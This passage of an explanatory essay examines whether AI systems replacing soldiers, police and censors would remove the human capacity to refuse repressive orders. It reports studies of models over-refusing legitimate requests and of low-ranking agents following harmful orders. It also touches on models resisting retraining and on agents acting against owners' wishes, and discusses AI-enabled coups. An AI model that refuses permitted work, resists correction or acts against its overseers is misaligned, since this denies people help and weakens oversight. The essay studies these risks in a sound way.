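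In an automated force, many orders would pass from one AI system to another. The odds that an AI system refused requests about power roughly doubled when users identified themselves as AI agents. This is mildly reassuring, but rank may have the opposite effect. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that lower-status AI agents in simulated hierarchies were more likely to follow harmful requests. If an automated army behaved like that, the lowest-ranking machines, those nearest the crowd, would be the least likely to refuse. In human armies, reluctance has sometimes come from below, as it did among Bangladesh's junior officers.

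### Refusing the ruler's opponents

In all these tests, a refusal protects someone from the person making the request. But people who resist a ruler also ask AI systems for help, and these systems refuse them too.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) collected 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair. In the other cases, the rule was unjust or absurd, the authority behind it was illegitimate, officials were applying it unfairly, or the user had a very good reason to break it. The authorities ranged from national governments and military commands to landlords, and one user was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The researchers excluded any case in which a reasonable person might defend the rule.

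Eighteen model versions from seven families failed to help in 75.4 percent of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience. That figure includes answers that offered sympathy or general information but left the user no better able to do what he had asked about. Some caution was reasonable, because more than half of these cases called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. But the models also failed to help in 59.6 percent of the cases that called for no such knowledge. In 57.5 percent of the cases, they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience but usually still declined to help.

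Models helped with 32.9 percent of requests to get around the rules of illegitimate authorities, slightly more than for other authorities. Grok 4 helped most often overall, at 58 percent, but it also helped with a third of the requests to get around fair rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive rather than more discerning.

China's government requires developers to keep their models from producing content that threatens state power or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether models treat politics in China differently from politics elsewhere. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

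| Where the activity took place | Four Chinese models refused | Four American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a detailed plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in Chinese cities. The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests that involved organizing other people and 32.6 percent of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organize people even when the purpose was to support the government. The Chinese government's censors have shown the same priorities, tolerating a fair amount of criticism while suppressing whatever might bring people together.

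This is preventive repression, carried out one request at a time by a program that people use for ordinary writing. Refusing a request leaves less trace than deleting a post, because only the person who asked sees the refusal. When users wrote in Chinese, the models often gave an evasive answer instead of openly refusing, which is even harder to notice. Liu and colleagues cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. American models were also more reluctant when the subject was China, though much less so.

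Such refusals can affect people in other countries. *An Export We Don’t Want*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, examined how AI models responded to requests for material criticizing the authorities in ten countries. The models, queried from Australia, refused 34 percent of the requests about the five countries that punish such criticism and 14 percent of the requests about the five that do not. The board warned of "censorship-by-proxy".

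A model that refused rulers and their opponents equally often would still favour the rulers, because a government can have a ministry write the plan instead, while a student organizing a march for the first time may have nobody else to ask.

### How a model's refusal differs from a soldier's

Copies of a model would tend to obey or refuse the same orders, just as they would share a hidden flaw. Their answers vary somewhat, because developers build in some randomness and each copy sees different information, but they vary far less than those of soldiers in a regiment. A ruler whose soldiers disagree about shooting can pick out the willing ones, but he can't do that if his machines all run on a model that reliably refuses. If the model complies, none of the machines will hold back.

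A ruler can also find out in advance whether an AI system will obey him. Ben Ali could not have tested whether his army would shoot except by ordering it to. With a model, a ruler could give a copy the same order a thousand times in private, and change the wording or the model until he was satisfied that it would obey. Uncertainty about what soldiers will do has probably kept rulers from giving many orders, and using machines could remove much of that uncertainty.

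Whoever controls a model's training can also change what it refuses. Hall points out that if the head of an AI company could alter its model at will, no test of the public version would reveal the change. When General Xu refused to command the 38th Army, China's leaders had to find another officer. A ruler with the means to retrain a model could instead make the same machines comply.

Developers could try to build a model that resists retraining for bad purposes, but if its judgement were faulty, nobody could correct it. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) lists the choice between submitting to retraining and preventing harm among the conflicts designers have to settle.

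In some ways, a model's refusal could be more dependable than a soldier's. The riot police officer in western Iran expected to die if he disobeyed, but that threat would not affect a model. A model's refusal also would not depend on whether others would shoot or whether the ruler seemed likely to fall, so it could protect a small crowd in a remote town as well as a huge one in the capital, which soldiers have rarely done. But a model that would fire on protesters would still do so if half the city had come out.

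Soldiers' ability to refuse orders checks a ruler's power, but it also lets them extract rents, such as cash bonuses or control of construction companies. If machines could be made to refuse to fire on peaceful crowds and otherwise do their work, they might give the public that check without the rents.

None of these tests involved a weapon. The models answered written requests, and most of the answers could have caused harm only if people had used them. A model that won't write a plan for a surveillance system has actually refused the request, so the tests are better evidence than a survey in which soldiers predict what they would do. They are much weaker evidence about an order to shoot. Many armed machines contain no language model. Software that finds a human shape and aims at it cannot consider who the person is or whether the order is lawful, so it cannot refuse as a soldier can.

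An AI system that coordinated many such machines might be able to refuse. Davidson imagines a general who commands an armoured corps of uncrewed vehicles, drones and robots through a single AI system. The general tells the system that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse the crowds. Developers could train such a system to understand military doctrine and judge which orders to carry out. If it obeyed, no person or machine further down the chain of command could refuse.

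### Rules written by developers

Developers have begun to write rules for such cases. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic reasons, much as Hume did, that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to regard itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it fairly and openly, and whether it is still subject to courts, elections or other checks.

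OpenAI has committed itself to similar limits. Martorell and colleagues note that it says its models should not erode participation in civic life. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the changes. Faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Because a dictator's orders also express human intent, whether the models would refuse to help with repression depends almost entirely on where those boundaries lie and how well the models keep to them.

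Hall found that models often broke their developers' stated policies, even though he tested the versions those policies describe. A company might also build a specialized model for a government, and an army would presumably want one. Anthropic's constitution covers the Claude models offered to the general public, and Anthropic has said that some specialized models do not fully fit that document.

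The rules can still be useful. If the companies with the best models refuse to help a ruler, he has to use worse ones, which may matter for planning a campaign of repression or running a force of thousands of robots. It matters less for recognizing faces in a crowd, which does not require the best model. The rules also give employees and journalists a public standard to hold a company to. But Hall writes in Free Systems that the head of a leading AI company, or a powerful official, will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. He concludes that restraints on such people have to come from outside the model.

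### Making AI follow the law

The law is one possible external restraint on AI agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the bounds of the law. Such agents would refuse to commit crimes for their principals or violate core parts of the constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey their principals regardless of the law. An official with AI henchmen would not need to find people willing to risk prison.

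The proposal spares a company from having to invent its own theory of legitimate power. It would help most against people who break the law to gain or keep office. Machines built this way would have refused to help the Pakistani officers who deposed Nawaz Sharif in 1999, and they would refuse to help an elected president stay in office after losing an election.

It is harder to apply when the law itself is in dispute. In a second version of Davidson's story, the general shows the AI an authentic memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the US executive branch. The memorandum finds the deployment lawful. The AI thinks the reasoning is bad, but it does not know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. Obeying may help a coup, but refusing would put the AI's own reading of the law above that of the officials whose job is to interpret it.

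A rough calculation shows the drawbacks of both policies. Suppose that an AI system receives 1,000 deployment orders with official legal approval over many years, that two of them are attempted coups, and that its own judgement is right 95 percent of the time. If it always defers to the officials, it stops neither coup. If it always follows its own judgement, it will probably stop both, but it will also refuse about 50 lawful orders, some of which may concern floods, riots or a real invasion. About 96 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. A government would soon replace such a system unless the system had a less drastic way to object, such as pausing to ask a court or a second official to confirm the order. In an emergency, this would delay the response, but by much less than a refusal would.

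Under a dictatorship the proposal can fail completely, because the ruler writes the law or appoints the people who interpret it. A Chinese court punished Xu for refusing the order to go to Beijing, and a machine that followed the law as that court read it would have obeyed. Such a machine might also enforce unjust laws more thoroughly than people do, because it would have no reason to ignore violations, as a policeman who thinks a ban on meetings is stupid can. Law-following AI would therefore protect a country with independent courts much better than one without them.

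Even lawful orders in a democracy can remove the means of refusing later ones. In another of Davidson's cases, the American armed forces have automated all their fighting units, but thousands of officers each control a different part, so directing the whole force still takes many people. Someone with full legal authority then orders an AI system to combine control of all the units in one command terminal. Carrying out the order hurts nobody, but afterwards anyone who holds the terminal, including someone who stole it, commands the whole force.

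### Several suppliers and no single commander

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. To prevent such concentrated control, they propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to write rules against helping with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and give several independent parties access to their most capable systems so that no small group has exclusive access.

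Using several suppliers makes a coup harder only if the plotter needs all of them. In *PowerBench*, models complied with about 59 percent of requests to take power from a society. If three suppliers' models each complied at that rate and decided independently, all three would comply about 20 percent of the time, and at least one would comply about 93 percent of the time. A government that buys three robot armies, each able to carry out a coup alone, has therefore made a coup easier than if it had bought one. It would do better to divide one army so that no part can take the capital alone, or to give each part the means to stop the others.

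In practice the models' decisions would not be independent, because developers learn from one another, train on much of the same text and may give their models similar weaknesses. An order worded cleverly enough to make one model comply might well work on another. Independent training and testing would matter as much as the number of companies supplying the models.

Dividing control of the robots resembles coup-proofing, which rulers apply to their officers but not to themselves. A ruler would readily forbid any general to direct more than a tenth of the robots while keeping the ability to direct them all himself. The proposal would restrain him only if a court, a legislature or some other body held part of the control and he could not take it back. That arrangement would also restore some of the bargaining that automated enforcement would remove, since anyone whose consent he needs can ask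 for something in return.

### Companies and elected governments

Many people object to letting a private company decide which orders a government's machines will obey. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Companies are unelected, have commercial interests, and may hold values that differ from the voters'. As Hall explains the objection, elected governments and the law already exist to govern what people do with tools, and a model often lacks the context to distinguish repression from ordinary administration. For example, a request to improve how an office moderates online comments could be either.

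Armies have long faced a similar problem. Nobody elected the American officers whose professional code requires them to disobey unethical orders, or the Bangladeshi generals who decided not to fire. If soldiers are sometimes right to refuse an elected leader, a machine in their place cannot always be wrong to do the same. The objection also depends on the government remaining accountable to voters, and an elected president who could suppress any protest with machines might stop worrying about the next election.

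But a company differs from a conscript army in how few people control it. Soldiers number in the thousands and come from the public, and a general who wants to lead them into politics has to persuade them. A few executives and engineers could decide what every copy of a model refuses. If one company supplied the whole force, its refusal would be a veto, and it could use the same position to ask for favours. That is another reason to want several suppliers. A company that only declines a contract does much less. Like a soldier who stays in his barracks while others march, it doesn't stop the government from hiring another company or sending people instead.

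Hall thinks both sides are partly right. He wants developers to make models better at recognizing what they are helping to build, and he wants democratic, regulatory and contractual processes to determine when a model should act on what it recognizes. A legislature, for example, could specify in advance which orders military and police AI must refuse, such as firing on unarmed crowds or closing the legislature, and could require outside tests before the government buys a system. The companies would then carry out a public rule instead of their own, and the government could not complain that an unelected firm had overruled it.

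A legislature that a president controls could repeal such a rule, and a government in a hurry could ignore it. The rule would be hardest to remove if changing the machines required the agreement of several institutions, and if soldiers and police who could refuse orders stayed in service while those institutions learned whether the machines did what the law required.

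## What has been automated so far, and which people are still needed

Automation has so far replaced almost none of the soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order. Governments have automated surveillance more than the use of force, but surveillance still takes a good deal of human labour.

### Censors and informers

In the early 2010s, Chinese censors still deleted posts mostly by hand. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes thousands of Communist Party and police employees doing this work. By 2021, machine-learning programs had begun to help these censors and in some cases to replace them. The programs were cheaper, and users found them harder to notice and evade. A single censor could not protect the government's critics for long, because a colleague could delete any post the censor had spared. But any of the thousands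 of censors could leak what the government wanted hidden, and replacing them with programs leaves fewer people who know it.

A ruler who censors heavily also comes to depend on regional officials and security services to tell him what is happening, and they can use that dependence for their own ends. Surveillance data sent directly to the capital could reduce it.

Better surveillance can also save a government money without changing soldiers' pay. Karpa and colleagues cite two studies for the finding that it lets a government spend less on the public and still reduce people's willingness to revolt by the same amount. If the police know which hundred people might lead a protest, the government can arrest or buy off those hundred and has less reason to subsidize everyone's bread.

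### Facial recognition and police jobs in China

The best evidence on how automated surveillance affects protests and the police comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from companies that make facial recognition software, and found 28,023 signed by public security agencies. Under one of these, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang was to get a system that covered at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the province.

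Police bought more of this software after unrest. When a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) had about 18 more incidents of unrest, police signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. That increase in unrest is one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies. Software purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations, and purchases of surveillance cameras by about 0.43.

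Places with many protests might buy more technology for other reasons, such as fast economic growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of protests. On a day when people were protesting somewhere in China, thunder or rain in a prefecture affected whether people protested there too, and a thunderstorm is unlikely to affect police contracts three months later in any other way. When they looked only at the unrest predicted by the weather, the response was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

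It is harder to tell whether the software reduced unrest, because police bought more of it where they had already seen trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this, the researchers compared how much unrest followed the same kind of weather in prefectures with different amounts of software. One standard deviation more software cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, from twelve extra incidents to nine, for example. Cameras alone did little, but the same increase in both software and cameras cut the effect by at least half.

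The software's apparent effect probably doesn't come from competent local governments both buying more technology and having fewer protests, since facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest. The study's reliance on news reports is a weaker point, because the Chinese state controls the press. Beraja and colleagues answer that censors have mostly left local unrest alone, and that the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of incident. But police with better surveillance might have become better at keeping protests out of the news, which would exaggerate the software's effect. The estimate of a quarter is also fairly imprecise, and the researchers do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

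Their findings on police jobs are the most relevant to a ruler's dependence on people. A year after a local police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of its recruits went into desk jobs rather than patrol. The software could do some of what patrol officers had done, but someone had to analyse its output.

Lower hiring changes a police force slowly. Suppose a force of 1,000 normally loses 50 officers a year and hires 50. If it hires a fifth fewer, it shrinks by ten a year and still has about 900 officers after a decade. There is even less public evidence on police pay, and a smaller force may not be much cheaper, because the desk jobs need more skill. If six desk officers on one and a half times the wage replaced ten patrol officers, the wage bill would fall by only 10 percent.

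Desk officers can also withhold cooperation, for example by ignoring a match between a protester's face and a name on a list. But an officer who did this would be acting alone, the system might record what he did, and no other officer would see him and follow his example.

The government now also needs software companies, but not any particular one. More than a thousand facial recognition firms had won at least one public security contract, so a firm that refused could expect a competitor to take its place. Few had reason to refuse, because the contracts helped their business. Two years after its first contract from a police force that had recently faced unrest, a firm had developed about ten more software products than it otherwise would have and was about three times as likely to start exporting.

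Part of the firms' gain probably comes from government data. The ruler loses very little by sharing it, because the police still have their data after a company uses it to improve a product for shops. The ruler gives up more by letting the army own a construction company. Beraja and colleagues also suggest that a regime's promise not to seize AI firms may be more believable if the regime keeps needing them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, soldiers likewise trust the elite's promises of future pay because the elite will keep needing them.

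### From a match to an arrest

Somebody still has to act on what the software finds. In Moscow, a system called Sfera searches for faces on metro cameras, and officers at the station detain the passengers it identifies. Police have used it to stop people on their way to protests.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Sfera with five other systems, including a Chinese policing platform, American licence-plate readers and British facial recognition vans. It identifies features that help authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. One is that governments combined administrative records and gave the police access to them. When a policeman had to ask a housing office for a file, the clerk might have refused or taken three weeks to find it. If the file is already in the police system, he doesn't need to ask the clerk.

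Sania and colleagues also found that the people who were supposed to oversee these systems often failed to follow the oversight rules, which made their oversight worthless. A government can therefore keep a person in the process who no longer exercises judgement. An officer who approves two hundred matches in a shift is unlikely to stop and consider whether a particular arrest is right.

The officers who make the arrests can still refuse, but they have less reason to than soldiers facing a crowd. They detain one person at a time, at a ticket barrier or a front door, with no crowd to appeal to them as brothers or to make them think the government might fall. If police in Leipzig had detained a few hundred organizers at railway stations on the morning of the 1989 march, each officer would have seen only a routine arrest.

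### Tear gas from drones in Albania

On November 28, 2026, police in Albania's capital, Tirana, dropped tear gas from drones on anti-government protesters, according to Telegraf.rs' *Pogledajte kako je policija u Tirani na demonstrante bacala suzavac IZ DRONOVA!* (2026). The Ukrainian news agency УНН's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026) reports that security forces "probably" used drones this way and that 61 people were hurt during the protests.

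The drones worked alongside people. 24 Orë's *Dronët me gaz lotsjellës* (2026) reports that when the drones were used, the protesters had already pulled back to the city's main square and a police truck was still spraying water. One drone came down, and a photograph of its circuit board showed the name Specrys, which Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve* links to an Israeli company that reportedly makes equipment for dispersing tear gas. Albania's police may therefore depend on a foreign supplier for parts.

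About four weeks earlier, a police drone monitoring another protest had crashed on a boulevard in Tirana. Protesters walked towards it, and officers had to rescue it (Gashi, 2026, *Rrëzohet droni i policisë, efektivët ndërhyjnë me “mish e shpirt*).

None of these accounts describes drones that chose their own targets. People presumably flew them and loaded the gas, and other officers held streets and made arrests on the ground. A pilot is safer than a policeman throwing tear gas by hand and less likely to recognize a neighbour from above, which could make him more willing to carry out the order. But police in most countries already agree to use tear gas, so the drones in Tirana probably replaced officers who would have obeyed. A drone with a gun would better test whether distance makes people more willing to obey, because orders to use live fire have most often divided armed forces.

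### Drones and robots in war

Armies have automated much more than police have, most visibly in Ukraine. Soldiers there fly small attack drones from shelters behind the front and steer ground robots that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and sometimes fire guns. This keeps people out of the most dangerous places, but the work still takes many people. Besides the pilot, a drone team needs someone to prepare the explosives, and often someone to navigate or watch the video from a second drone. Others repair the machines, charge batteries and work around enemy jamming. Larger aircraft need larger staffs. Two people fly an American Reaper drone, but many more launch, maintain and arm it and study its video.

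Ukraine's experience with drones shows that a small team can kill from a distance, but it is much weaker evidence that a small team could run a city. A drone attack on a tank is over once the tank is destroyed, while a ruler who wants a quiet capital needs people to search houses, guard prisoners and stand outside the ministries for years. Quinlivan estimates that keeping order by force in a city of a million takes about 20,000 people.

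Some defensive weapons have picked their own targets for years. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun shoot down incoming rockets and missiles, which requires little judgement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that armed forces in a few conflicts have used drones that choose and attack their own targets, but that these drones are not yet widely deployed.

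As weapons become more autonomous, some people would move from flying the machines to supervising them. These supervisors may be hard to do without, because AI agents have already acted against their owners' wishes, as METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026.

### Autonomous weapons in policing

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) predicts that police, as well as armies, will use autonomous weapons. International standards allow police to use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and to kill only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could meet those standards. It might miss the meaning of a tone of voice or a facial expression, and it could not calm people by talking to them. The machine might also frighten someone and then mistake that fear for a threat.

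Human Rights Watch doubts that machines will ever read people as well as police officers can. This is the weakest part of its argument, because AI has improved very quickly and many police officers read crowds badly. The skill also matters less to a ruler who wants a square cleared and does not care which protesters are peaceful.

Human Rights Watch warns that an abusive government could frighten people out of protesting merely by threatening to use armed machines. Reminding Algerians in 2019 that their army was largely conscripts made them more willing to march. If the army had consisted of robots, a reminder of that would presumably have made them less willing. A few armed machines on display might therefore prevent protests that they could not have put down, and the government would need fewer people in reserve.

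Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, in policing as well as in war. As a side effect, the treaty would preserve some of the jobs in which a person can refuse an order.

Governments had another chance to start work on a treaty in November 2026, at a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating rules to limit killing by machines without human control. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

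*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the text was weakened between drafts, though Løvold is hardly neutral, since he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, states were only going to "elaborate" an instrument, and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

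The countries agreed to continue talks until 2028 but did not promise that the result would be binding. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing such weapons. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a delay.

Even if the Geneva talks had succeeded, they might not have protected protesters. Human Rights Watch notes that talks under this convention have concentrated on armed conflict. A government could accept strict limits on autonomous weapons in war and still use them against its own citizens, unless the agreement also covered policing.

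### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The clearest public case of an AI supplier withholding its consent is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused two days later.

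On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

The government argues that an unelected company should not be able to forbid something lawful, but its case is also about control of the product. An AI company may be able to change how its model behaves, whereas a rifle works the same way whatever its manufacturer thinks of the war. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that a federal appeals court accepted Anthropic's influence over its models as a security risk. The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25 and found "ample support" for its conclusion.

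In August, according to the same law firm, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. appeals court to rehear the case it had lost there. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also says he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that, if the ruling stands, American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

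On November 20, while the request was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Since 2018, the court had reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases.

Any government that relies on AI has reason to worry about a supplier that can change the model after delivery, and a government that had replaced its soldiers with AI would have far more reason. But a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can normally go elsewhere. The Pentagon went further and also treated Claude as a risk in the work its contractors do for it, which makes it much more expensive for the next company to refuse.

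Anthropic rejected terms that would have covered future uses, unlike General Xu, who refused one order about a particular crowd. A rule made in advance can stop a whole category of orders, but the surveillance clause protected only Americans.

An AI supplier may also be harder to replace than a general. China's leaders replaced Xu in just over two weeks, while the Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Claude. But Anthropic never tried to switch Claude off, so the dispute does not show what would happen if a supplier withdrew its models during a crisis.

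The company could refuse largely because it could go to court, and one court agreed with it. A Chinese firm that refused the police would have much less protection. Beraja and colleagues note that even China's most successful entrepreneurs can lose their property to the state. Suppliers are therefore less able to restrain a dictator, the ruler who most needs it, than an elected government with independent courts.

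### Armies that nobody has replaced

No known government has replaced its army, or even its riot police, with machines. China has bought an enormous amount of surveillance technology but still keeps about two million soldiers. When protests threatened Iran's government in January 2026, it still relied on people to shoot protesters.

The Chinese hiring figures suggest that automated surveillance lets fewer police officers do more. But the figures cover only one country and software that is now at least six years old. AI has improved greatly since then, so they may understate what current systems can do.

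There is even less evidence on whether rulers will keep paying for loyalty. Rulers still need their armies, so none has yet been able to test whether he could safely stop. In the modified version of Dragu and Przeworski's model, pay holds steady until automation is well advanced. If that happens in practice, a general's income today is a poor guide to what he will receive once the ruler no longer needs him.
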